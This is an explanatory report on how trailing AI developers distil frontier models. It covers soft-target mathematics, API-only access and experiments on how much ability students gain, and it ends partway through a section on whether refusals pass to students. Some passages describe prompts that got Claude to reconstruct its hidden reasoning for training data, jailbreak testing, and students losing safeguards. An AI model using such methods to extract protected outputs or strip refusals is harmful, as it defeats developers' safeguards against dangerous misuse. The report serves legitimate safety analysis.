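# Distillation of frontier AI models by developers who trail them

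## What distillation is and how one developer learns from another's model

Distillation means training one artificial intelligence (AI) model on the outputs of another. It became publicly disputed in January 2025, when OpenAI said that the Chinese startup DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled" its models, as Semafor reported in *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025). Besides its commercial stakes, the dispute raises the safety question of whether developers who trail a leader can learn a capability from its models even when the leader withholds that capability or releases it only with safeguards against dangerous use.

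In distillation, a model called the student trains on the outputs of another model, called the teacher. The student's developer gets only examples of the teacher's behaviour, not its parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers that make up the model. Anyone who stole the file containing those weights would have the whole model. Toner (2026), who leads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, told the US Senate that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of development but cannot deliver a complete model. The student's developer still needs a model to start from, computing power, and the skill to turn the examples into a working system.

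### The teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, three researchers at Google, gave distillation its classic form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to compress a large, slow model, or a group of models whose predictions they averaged, into a small one that a company could afford to run for many users. They trained the small model to copy the probabilities that the large model gives to every possible label, including the wrong ones. In their example, an image model has a small chance of mistaking a BMW for a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of mistaking it for a carrot. The ratio between those two probabilities contains information about how the large model generalises that is missing from the label "BMW" alone.

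A language model does much the same with tokens, the words or parts of words that it reads and writes. It gives each candidate for the next token a score, called a logit, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of candidate i, qᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over all candidates. T is the temperature, which normally equals 1. A higher T flattens the distribution, so that unlikely candidates gain weight. Suppose that a teacher is about to complete the sentence "The soup was too …" and that only three words are possible, with scores of 6, 4 and 0:

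| Next word | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 | Target if the student sees only the reply "hot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 6 | 87.9% | 54.7% | 100% |
| salty | 4 | 11.9% | 33.1% | 0% |
| purple | 0 | 0.2% | 12.2% | 0% |

In the classic method, the student trains on the softened column. Training adjusts its parameters to reduce the cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for a word and qᵢ is the student's, both at the same raised temperature. After training, the student goes back to T = 1. The temperature matters because at T = 1 a word like "purple" contributes almost nothing to the sum, so training would do little to correct the student's probability for it. Hinton and colleagues show that at very high temperatures the procedure amounts to minimising half the squared difference between the student's and the teacher's logits, or raw scores,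 provided that both sets average zero.

Their small experiments on handwritten digits show how much a student can learn from these soft targets. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. In another trial, the researchers removed every example of the digit 3 from the student's training material. After they corrected one setting that made the student answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like only from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

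### What a paying customer sees

Whether a follower can use this method depends on its access to the teacher. With an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama, anyone can download the parameters and compute every probability. A closed model stays on its owner's computers. Outsiders reach it through a chat application or an API, the interface through which other programs send requests, and usually get only text back. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, gives GPT-5 and Claude as examples of such models.

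The last column of the table shows how the mathematics changes. If the reply contains the word "hot", the student's developer knows that the teacher chose "hot" but nothing about the alternatives. The target therefore gives "hot" all the probability, the cross-entropy reduces to −log q(hot), and the procedure becomes ordinary training on example text, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. If two students both give "hot" 80%, and one puts the rest on "salty" while the other puts it on "purple", they receive the same penalty, even though "salty" is a more plausible word for soup.

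A follower can also learn the teacher's probabilities from its text, though more slowly than by seeing them directly. A customer who asks the same question many times will sometimes get "salty", and about twice in a thousand replies "purple". *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 research post from the AI startup Thinking Machines, explains that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, so training on it aims at the same objective as matching the probabilities. The follower needs more requests to make up for the missing information. Training on text also avoids a technical obstacle, since matching probabilities token by token normally requires both models to split text into the same tokens, and models from different companies often don't.

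The word "distillation" has a strict sense and an everyday one. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped build open models, wrote in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026) that strict distillation is not possible through an API, and that "synthetic data" would describe current practice better. Those who accuse DeepSeek and others of distillation use the everyday sense, which covers any training on a stronger model's outputs.

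### Five uses of a teacher

The simplest way to use a teacher model is to have it write example answers. A developer collects prompts, sends them to the teacher, throws out the poor replies and trains the student to reproduce the rest. Engineers call this supervised fine-tuning. The datasets have grown much larger. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts Stanford's 2023 Alpaca dataset at 52,000 prompts and roughly 10 million tokens, and OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, at over a million examples and some 10 billion tokens. By those figures, the average example grew from about 200 tokens to about 10,000.

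Much of the added length is reasoning. Recent models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. A student model trained only on the answer "21" learns one fact about one problem, but the trace also shows how the teacher split the problem up, where it checked itself and when it abandoned a bad approach. DeepSeek fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on traces from its own R1 model. Owners of closed models often hide the traces or show only a summary, partly to prevent others from training on them, but a customer can still ask the model to reconstruct its working. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that asked the company's model, Claude, to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. The result is a plausible way to reach the answer, but it may not match what the model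 did.

A teacher can also invent tasks. Given a few sample problems, it can write thousands of new ones or make existing ones harder. These tasks are used for reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to the better attempts. The student may never see an answer from the teacher, because a program can check whether the student's code runs or its sum is right. The teacher's tasks are valuable because good prompts are now often the hardest part of a dataset to get, especially when each task needs a working software environment, according to Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026).

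For many tasks, a program can't check the answer, but the teacher model can grade it. The teacher may choose the better of two replies or score a reply against a rubric. For a request to suggest five ancient artefacts for an exhibition, the rubric might ask whether the reply names exactly five and whether each comes from a different culture. Model grading is attractive because it is cheaper than human grading. Lambert's textbook estimates that one human judgement costs a dollar or more, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. But reinforcement learning requires grading every attempt, and Lambert doubts that trailing developers can afford to use the strongest closed models for this at scale. He expects those models to matter more for generating examples early in training.

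Answers, traces, tasks and grades all arrive as text, so none of these four uses needs the teacher's probabilities. The fifth use, correcting what the student writes, needed them in its standard form. Engineers call it on-policy distillation, and it addresses a weakness of learning from examples. A student trained only on the teacher's work sees only the situations the teacher gets into. When the student works alone, a mistake the teacher would not have made can put it in an unfamiliar situation and lead to more mistakes. Lambert offers a classic analysis of imitation as an analogy for language models, not a guarantee. In that analysis, the accumulated error can grow with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the error. Feedback on the student's own attempts can reduce this to growth in proportion to the length.

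In on-policy distillation, then, the student writes and the teacher scores each token:

score = log p(token | teacher) − log p(token | student)

If the student gave a token a probability of 40% and the teacher would have given it 4%, the score is about −2.3, and training makes that choice less likely. Thinking Machines gives an example in which a small student answers a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as if it were plain arithmetic, ignoring that ice melts. The scoring penalizes the tokens that begin the mistake but puts almost no penalty on the wrong final answer, which follows predictably from the text before it. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have indicated only that the attempt failed. The more precise feedback greatly reduces the computing needed. In figures from Alibaba's Qwen team that Thinking Machines cites, reinforcement learning raised a student's score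 on a mathematics competition from 55.0% to 67.6% using 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% using about 1,800.

### Correcting a student with text alone

If on-policy distillation required the teacher's probabilities, only a closed model's owner could use it as a teacher in the most efficient way. Since late 2025, several research groups have looked for ways to do without those probabilities. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to tell the teacher's replies from the student's, and rewarded the student for replies that this judge scored highly. With 200,000 prompts and GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, a student with 14 billion parameters scored 52.1 on a test of chat quality, compared with 51.7 for the teacher and 50.6 for a student that had only trained on the teacher's answers.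 The same student scored 50.0 before any distillation, which is too close to the teacher's score for the test to show how much of the teacher's ability the student acquired.

Tests in which models act as agents, calling tools and carrying out long tasks, leave more room to see a difference. In *ActionOPD*, Yuan, Yi and colleagues (2026) let the student reach a point in a task, asked the teacher three times what it would do there, and rewarded the student for proposing the same action, even if it was worded differently. Their students gained between 3.3 and 6.9 percentage points across four benchmarks. The largest gain took a student from 30.8 to 37.7, still far below its teacher's 71.2. On customer-service tasks, they also compared their text-only method directly with the standard one, which uses the teacher's probabilities. The text-only version scored 0.4 points higher on single attempts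 but lower on the share of tasks that the student completed in all four attempts, so losing the probabilities did fairly little harm in that setting.

*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting the student choose when to query the teacher. The student sends a question in ordinary language, continues with the task, and keeps a record of the attempt if it succeeds. Later it tries the task again without help, while a second copy of the student, which can read the successful record, scores every token. This restores the per-token signal using the student's own probabilities, which its developer can always see. On 640 agent tasks, the method raised a small student's score from 45.3 to 59.8, compared with 80.7 for the teacher.

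In the same experiment, Luo and colleagues also tested five earlier text-only methods, including those of Chi and Yuan. The best of these reached 51.2, below the 54.2 reached by a student trained with reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher. Text-only correction of a student's work is therefore possible and improving, but it is not yet reliable, and a trailing developer that can run reinforcement learning well may do better without some versions of it.

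### Permission, and who the followers are

None of these techniques is improper in itself. Developers routinely distil their own models. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, as Toner told the Senate, and Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method". According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a survey of developers' technical reports, many developers now use distillation to combine skills as well as to shrink models. DeepSeek trains separate specialists for fields such as mathematics and coding, then distils them into a single model, and the chipmaker Nvidia does the same with more than ten specialists. Because these companies own both teacher and student, they have full access to the teacher's probabilities.

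The dispute is about permission. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to their models on terms that forbid customers from using the outputs to build competing models. The companies and US officials call distillation that breaks an owner's terms a "distillation attack". Academic researchers also train on closed models' outputs, and Toner says most people in the field accept this as long as the result does not compete commercially.

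Those three companies are the leaders, the developers at the frontier of capability. The followers are more varied than the accusations suggest. The most prominent are Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax, all of which Anthropic has accused by name. Others are Western startups. Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. This was lawful because Kimi is an open model. The rest are academic and non-profit groups. Lambert's own project, the open model Olmo 3, used millions of hours of processor time to produce synthetic data. The Kimi case also shows that other developers can learn from a follower's model. If Moonshot did learn from Claude, as Anthropic alleges, some of what it learned may have reached Thinking Machines, an American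 startup, without that company ever sending Claude a request.

The leaders' safety promises do not bind followers. Each of the three leaders has published a framework that describes severe risks from its own systems, such as helping amateurs carry out a biological attack, and how the company plans to manage them. A company that trains a model on Claude's answers does not take on Anthropic's commitments about testing or release, and its model does not come with the filters that Anthropic runs on its own service. The follower may write its own rules, or its government may impose some. But if the follower publishes the student model's weights, anyone can download and retrain the model, and neither the follower nor the original leader can withdraw those copies.

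## Experiments on how much ability a student gains from its teacher

Since 2023, researchers have measured how much a student gains from distillation by training it on a teacher's answers and comparing its test scores with the teacher's and with its own from before the training. The first students mostly learned to imitate their teachers' style. From late 2024, students trained on reasoning traces made large gains in mathematics and programming, although most still scored below the teacher.

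### The chatbots of 2023

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford (2023) built Alpaca by fine-tuning LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, on 52,000 answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The OpenAI model also generated almost all of the tasks, starting from 175 human-written examples. The data cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. Five of the researchers compared the two models' answers without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

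Later the same month, in LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), a team from several universities trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations. Users had posted these on a public website, so the team could collect them without sending requests to OpenAI. Training cost about $300. When GPT-4 scored both models' answers to 80 questions, Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's. The team called this evaluation non-scientific. It warned that GPT-4 was poor at judging mathematics and code, and that Vicuna was weak at reasoning.

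In both cases the score depended on whether a judge liked the answer. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether the students had also become more capable. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the students did no better than their base models on benchmarks of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, and training on more ChatGPT data did not help.

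The students learned to imitate ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained student did so 81% of the time. When ChatGPT answered the same question again, it used a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the student's explanation of a machine-learning technique had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list and a summary, but its content was entirely wrong.

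The same researchers also ran a narrower test. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of a benchmark called Natural Questions, and trained students on those alone. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Before distillation | After broad ChatGPT conversations | After 6,000 targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
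| ChatGPT (teacher) | 31 | – | – |

Training on broad imitation data made the students worse at answering factual questions. Training on a much smaller, targeted dataset narrowed the 11-point gap between the larger student and ChatGPT by 7 points.

Gudibande and colleagues explain the broad failure by arguing that a model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, from a large part of the web. Their ChatGPT data was about a thousand times smaller. Fine-tuning on so little text mainly teaches a model how to present knowledge it already has. It can even do harm by teaching the student to guess confidently when it lacks the relevant knowledge.

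This explanation fits the models and data of 2023 well. The students were weak, and using a larger student improved scores far more than adding ChatGPT data did. The data were ordinary conversations, which seldom contained long solutions to hard problems. The researchers used only plain supervised fine-tuning, and they said that reinforcement learning and better ways of choosing examples might change their conclusion. They expected imitation to work for a developer that already had a strong model and wanted to avoid paying people to write examples. Within two years, many trailing developers were in that position.

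### What reasoning traces changed

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Two months later, *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reported that training on tens of thousands of distilled solutions was enough for a student model to beat o1-preview, one version of o1. The student was Qwen2.5-Math-72B, Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter mathematics model. It solved 13 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, while o1-preview solved 12.

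However, according to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a review of attempts to reproduce o1, the team distilled o1-mini rather than o1-preview, prompting it to expand the summary of its working, which is all that customers see. On the same test o1-mini solved 21 problems, so the student was still far behind its teacher. Huang and colleagues' comparison also leaves out the Qwen model's score before distillation, so readers cannot tell how much of the 13 came from OpenAI's model.

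In a cleaner experiment, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (*s1*, 2025) collected 59,000 questions, each with a reasoning trace from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and cut them to 1,000, covering 50 subjects. When choosing most of the 1,000, they excluded any question that either of two Qwen models could already solve. The student was the larger of the two, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned for 26 minutes on 16 processors, or about seven processor-hours. Its AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions, rose from 49.0% to 56.6%.

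The researchers also used a method that needs no training. When the student was about to stop working, their software suppressed the stop signal and inserted the word "Wait", which often led the student to recheck its answer. This raised the student's AIME score to 56.7%, one problem short of the Gemini teacher's 60.0% on the 30-problem test.

A thousand examples cannot contain much mathematics, and an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of their final answers correct. The student seems to have learned working habits, such as trying an approach, checking it and going back, and to have applied them to mathematics it already knew. This agrees with what Gudibande and colleagues said about fine-tuning, but by 2025 the student knew much more (it scored 84.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, before seeing any traces), and the habits it copied were useful for solving problems. The choice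 of examples also mattered, since 1,000 chosen at random did much worse than the selected set, while training on all 59,000 brought little further gain.

Larger datasets can still raise a student's scores. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six open Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples from R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 72.6% on AIME, compared with 79.8% for R1. Muennighoff and colleagues list another 32-billion-parameter model, Bespoke-32B, which was trained on 17,000 examples from R1 and scored 63.3%. If the two students are otherwise comparable, 17,000 examples produced most of the gain, and about 780,000 more added roughly nine points.

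The smallest R1 student, with 1.5 billion parameters, shows how uneven the gains can be. It scored 28.9% on AIME, ahead of GPT-4o at 9.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 16.0%. On GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of scientific knowledge, it scored 33.8%, far behind GPT-4o at 49.9% and Claude at 65.0%. It also trailed both models on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

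A follower with enough computing power could train its model by reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher. Guo and colleagues compared this approach with distillation at the same model size. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Base by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of over 5 million attempts across the run. They compared the resulting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, with the student distilled from R1 and with QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own reasoning model of that size. Scores are percentages, and the majority-vote column is based on the most common answer from many attempts.

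| Model | Training | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, majority vote | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 47.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba's undisclosed method | 50.0 | 60.0 | 90.6 | 54.5 | 41.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 samples from R1 | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
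| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | The teacher | 79.8 | 86.7 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Distillation scored higher on every test, by 25.6 points on AIME and 17.0 on LiveCodeBench. It was also much cheaper for the student's developer, who only had to fine-tune on the samples two or three times because the teacher's developer had already paid for the exploration. DeepSeek reports that the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, R1's predecessor, took 101,000 processor-hours, or about $202,000 at rental prices, and that creating fine-tuning data took 5,000 hours, or $10,000. Neither figure includes the cost of the base model.

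The result depends heavily on model size, though. A large model can apparently learn through reinforcement learning much of what a small one has to learn from a teacher. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters and got no meaningful improvement on AIME, because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. On the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 base model, the same general method raised the AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9% without training on a teacher's traces, which is within two points of the finished R1's score.

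The base model may still have learned indirectly from a teacher, because its training data included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek tested for this with Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before o1 and so could not have absorbed o1's reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME score to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-following version. Reasoning can therefore develop without traces from a reasoning model, though it remained limited at 7 billion parameters. R1's 7-billion-parameter student, which started from a newer Qwen model, scored 55.5%.

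DeepSeek tried only one reinforcement learning recipe at 32 billion parameters, and a better one might have narrowed the gap. Models distilled from small datasets are also easier to beat than one distilled from 800,000 samples. In *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning* (2025), researchers started a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,300 seed samples, then trained it on its own shortest correct solutions. The resulting model beat two distilled models of the same size on every test except AIME 2024, where one trained on 3,900 distilled samples scored slightly higher. DeepSeek also left out distillation followed by reinforcement learning, the combination a serious follower would most likely use. Its researchers expected that adding reinforcement learning would improve their students substantially.

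### Why the strongest model may not be the best teacher

A student can learn more from a weaker teacher. The *OpenThoughts* (2025) project, which built one of the largest open collections of reasoning examples, generated the same kind of data with different teachers. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, by an average of 1.9% on code and 2.6% on mathematics. Yet R1 is the stronger model on many tests, leading QwQ-32B by 8% on GPQA Diamond and by 23% on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

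A likely reason is that a student learns more easily from text close to what it might have written itself. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for this in multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which DeepSeek and Nvidia use to combine specialist models into one. Developers use this method because reinforcement learning in one field tends to erode a model's skill in another. The specialists and the student all start as copies of the same model, and each specialist scores the student's attempts in its own field.

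Ma and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Xiaomi, tested the method with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and three specialists, in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. They also trained a student on the specialists' text alone. In another run, they replaced the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is better at mathematics. The scores, in per cent, include IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether it can fix real software faults.

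| Model | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | IFBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student at the start | 45.4 | 54.5 | 42.7 | 35.8 |
| Specialist teachers | 54.8 | 63.7 | 78.4 | 51.2 |
| Student trained on the specialists' text | 51.6 | 63.4 | 81.0 | 45.8 |
| Student scored by the specialists | 51.5 | 65.3 | 77.9 | 50.4 |
| Same, with the larger outside mathematics teacher | 45.6 | 51.6 | 79.3 | 50.6 |

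With its own specialists as teachers, the student closed between 91% and 95% of the gap to them in each field. With the stronger outside teacher, it gained nothing in mathematics and ended below its starting score on AIME 2026. In a variant of the training that uses more of the teacher's probabilities, its scores fell below 1% on both AIME tests. The outside teacher's probabilities differed from the student's almost five times as much as the specialist's did. The student therefore kept producing text to which the outside teacher assigned low probability, and the training mostly penalized that text while giving little indication of how to improve it.

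This failure concerns training on token probabilities, which closed models do not provide. Students can learn from the text of quite different models, as Qwen did from Gemini in the s1 experiment, but a similar pattern seems to hold for text. Lambert reports that the leading open projects have struggled to update their recipes to use the strongest models as teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected one. A leader that withholds its best model therefore does not necessarily deprive followers of their best teacher, particularly when good open-weight models are available.

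### What distillation adds to current open models

Lambert, writing in 2026, credits distillation with a smaller benefit to open models than the R1 comparison would suggest. He thinks it helps most at the start of fine-tuning, especially when a developer moves into a field where the leaders are far ahead. His example is CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics problems. A follower could collect some prompts, obtain a frontier model's solutions and use them for a first round of training. After that, he says, the developer still has to generate and filter more data and then run extensive reinforcement learning before the model approaches the level of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, two leading Chinese open models.

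He thinks the share of performance that comes from distillation has been falling. Before developers scaled up reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on examples supplied most of the improvement over the base model, and now it supplies less of it. He also thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 probably came out too late to have contributed to either Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2.

Lambert offers this as a practitioner's judgement and has no experiment that isolates the effect. The figures from Ma and colleagues are consistent with it. Their student had already been fine-tuned on other developers' outputs when the study began, including instruction-following examples from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. It scored 42.7% on IFBench at that point, and the specialist scored 78.4% after reinforcement learning. In software engineering, reinforcement learning added 15 points. Ma and colleagues do not give scores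 from before the fine-tuning, so how much of the student's ability came from those outputs is unknown.

The share of the final score may also understate the value of a few examples. Reinforcement learning strengthens a model's successful attempts, so it has nothing to strengthen when the model never solves a certain kind of problem. DeepSeek's researchers credit their base model's training on a wide range of mathematics and code with letting it produce plausible solutions from which reinforcement learning could select. In a field where a follower's model cannot yet do this, a small set of a leader's solutions might make the later training possible. This would fit Lambert's point about new fields, but none of these experiments tests it directly.

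### How far the gains spread beyond the sampled field

The 2023 test of factual questions suggested that students gain most in the fields where their developers collect examples, and later results are mostly consistent with this. In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a general-purpose Qwen model of 72 billion parameters on about 10,000 mathematical solutions from o1 models, half of them translated into Chinese. The model's score on one set of Chinese factual questions fell from 69.1% to 62.7%, and its scores on two other factual tests fell slightly. However, the model became somewhat less likely to accept a user's false premise.

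On two sets of open-ended questions, however, its ratings rose considerably, from 81.6 to 88.0 and from 77.2 to 87.2. The researchers take this as a sign that reflective habits carry over from mathematics to general conversation. That may be true, but longer and more careful-looking answers also appeal to judges, as the 2023 studies found. The drop in factual accuracy is a reason to be cautious about reading the higher ratings as greater ability. (Whether students also pick up a teacher's refusals and other safeguards is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

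How much a student gains also depends on the kind of task. When Ma and colleagues trained a student on the specialists' text alone, it slightly surpassed its teacher at following instructions but closed only 65% of the gap in software engineering. A software task can take dozens of steps, which leaves more room for the errors that build up in students trained only on a teacher's work. Trailing developers that rely on a closed model's text face the same problem, and coding agents are among the products they most want to copy.

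### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Gudibande and colleagues wrote that the teacher's ability roughly sets an upper limit for the student, and Huang and colleagues repeated the claim for o1. The claim is nearly true by construction for pure imitation, because training that rewards only agreement with the teacher can at best produce a copy of it.

A developer can partly overcome the limit set by the teacher's ability by checking the teacher's answers. Guo and colleagues report that R1 solved 79.8% of AIME problems on a single attempt, but solved 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts. A developer that samples a teacher many times and keeps only the correct solutions can therefore train the student on solutions that the teacher finds only occasionally. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. It also takes more requests, because the developer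 has to pay for the incorrect solutions too.

Reinforcement learning can remove the limit altogether, since it rewards results whether or not a teacher would have produced them. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 model combines the two kinds of feedback, according to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), a survey of models that handle text, images and sound. In simplified form, the training signal for each token is:

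signal = teacher's score for the token + α × reward for the finished attempt

The number α sets how much the correctness of the result counts toward the reward. Training rewards only agreement with the teachers when α is zero, but a positive α adds a reward for correct solutions, including those to which the teachers gave a low probability.

Some students have slightly outperformed their teachers without this extra term. Ma and colleagues used multi-teacher distillation on MiMo-V2-Flash, an earlier Xiaomi model with 309 billion parameters, and the student beat the relevant specialist on five of seven benchmarks. Its largest lead was 1.8 points, on a mathematics competition, and it scored 2.2 points below the specialist on IFBench. Differences this small may be partly chance, although skills from one specialist could also have helped the student in another's field. Either way, the developer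 gets a single model about as good as each specialist in its own field.

There is little evidence that a follower can surpass another developer's model by distillation alone. Sky-T1, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 17,000 examples from QwQ-32B-Preview, scored 56.8% on GPQA Diamond against its teacher's 54.5%, according to figures that Muennighoff and colleagues collected. The difference is about five of the test's 198 questions, and Sky-T1 was well behind its teacher on both mathematics tests. The student that Chi and colleagues trained on GPT-5-Chat also finished slightly ahead of its teacher, but it had started almost level on that test. Alpaca won 90 comparisons with its teacher and lost 89, which is close to a tie, and the results depended on which answers the researchers preferred. On AIME, the students of o1-mini, Gemini and R1 all finished behind their teachers. To get ahead,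 a follower would need to do its own reinforcement learning, which requires tasks, automatic checks and computing power that the teacher's answers do not provide.

### From small students to frontier models

Most of these students had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, while the followers in the current dispute train models many times larger. There are two reasons to expect distillation to matter less for these larger models. First, DeepSeek's small models needed distillation to reach a level that its largest model reached through reinforcement learning alone. Second, a strong student has less to gain. MiMo-V2-Flash scored 89.3% on AIME 2025 before its final distillation, which added 4.8 points.

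Larger students may do better in other respects. *Open-MOPD* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model trained by multi-teacher distillation remained behind its specialists, much further in some fields than in others, even when every task went to the right teacher. Part of the cause was that training gives each token equal weight, so a field with long answers gets more of the training than one with short answers. The 309-billion-parameter MiMo model had no comparable problem. AIME scores also rose with size among R1's four Qwen students, from 28.9% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55.5% at 7 billion, 69.7% at 14 billion and 72.6% at 32 billion. Most of that improvement came by 14 billion, and the gains shrank as the scores approached the teacher's.

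The tests are a further limitation. School competitions and short science questions were hard for models in 2024, but current models get close to full marks on some of them, so those tests can no longer measure how far a student is behind. On long tasks with tools, Luo and colleagues' student and the one that gained most in Yuan and colleagues' experiments both scored more than 20 points below their teachers. Those students were small, so the gaps may reflect their size as much as the difficulty of distilling such skills.

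A conclusive test would require a developer to train a frontier-sized model twice, with and without a closed model's outputs, and then give both versions the same reinforcement learning. None of these studies did that. The closest is DeepSeek's January 2025 comparison at 32 billion parameters, which stopped before the reinforcement learning stage that now produces much of a model's ability.

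## Experiments on whether safeguards and hidden traits pass to the student

American AI companies build safeguards to keep their models from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that models built through illicit distillation "are unlikely to retain those safeguards". Most experiments on small models support this claim for refusals, though the loss varies widely and often depends little on the teacher. Other experiments found that students can also pick up a teacher's attitudes from ordinary answers that never mention them, which complicates the claim.

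### Why ability and refusals can come apart

A closed model usually has two kinds of protection. Safety training teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, and the provider runs separate filters that check requests and replies. A student learns only from the answers its developer collects. A developer that wants a better coding model sends coding tasks, few of which lead to refusals, and it has reason to discard any refusals because they don't show the student how to code.

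The filters cannot pass to the student, because they are separate software and the customer sees at most a blocked reply. They can account for many of a service's refusals, though. DeepSeek tested its R1 model with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. The model rejected 79.8% of the requests, and *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the high rate to a separate risk control system. Copies that people run on their own computers lack this system, so DeepSeek advises developers to add a similar one.

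Safety training affects a model's answers, so a student trained on those answers could learn the safe behaviour. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compares the finished Gemini models with versions that had only pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. The two behaved similarly on tests of unsafe answers, excessive refusals and cheating. Distillers also use supervised fine-tuning to train a student on a teacher's text, so examples that included enough refusals might pass on much of the safe behaviour. The researchers caution that their result may not hold for other companies' models.

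### Refusals before and after training

Training on harmless reasoning examples can weaken a student's existing refusals. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) put 1,000 harmful questions to Alibaba's Qwen-32B-Instruct and to three reasoning models that they describe as its descendants, including s1.1, a later version of s1. They then trained s1.1 further on one of two sets of 1,000 safety examples. The first set contained short, fixed refusals, and the second, SafeChain, contained long reasoning about why to refuse. All figures are percentages.

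| Model | Harmful answers | GPQA science score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 |
| LIMO | 29.5 | 49.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 50.7 | 55.6 |
| s1.1 | 60.4 | 58.6 |
| s1.1 after short refusals | 0.8 | 35.4 |
| s1.1 after SafeChain | 30.8 | 51.5 |

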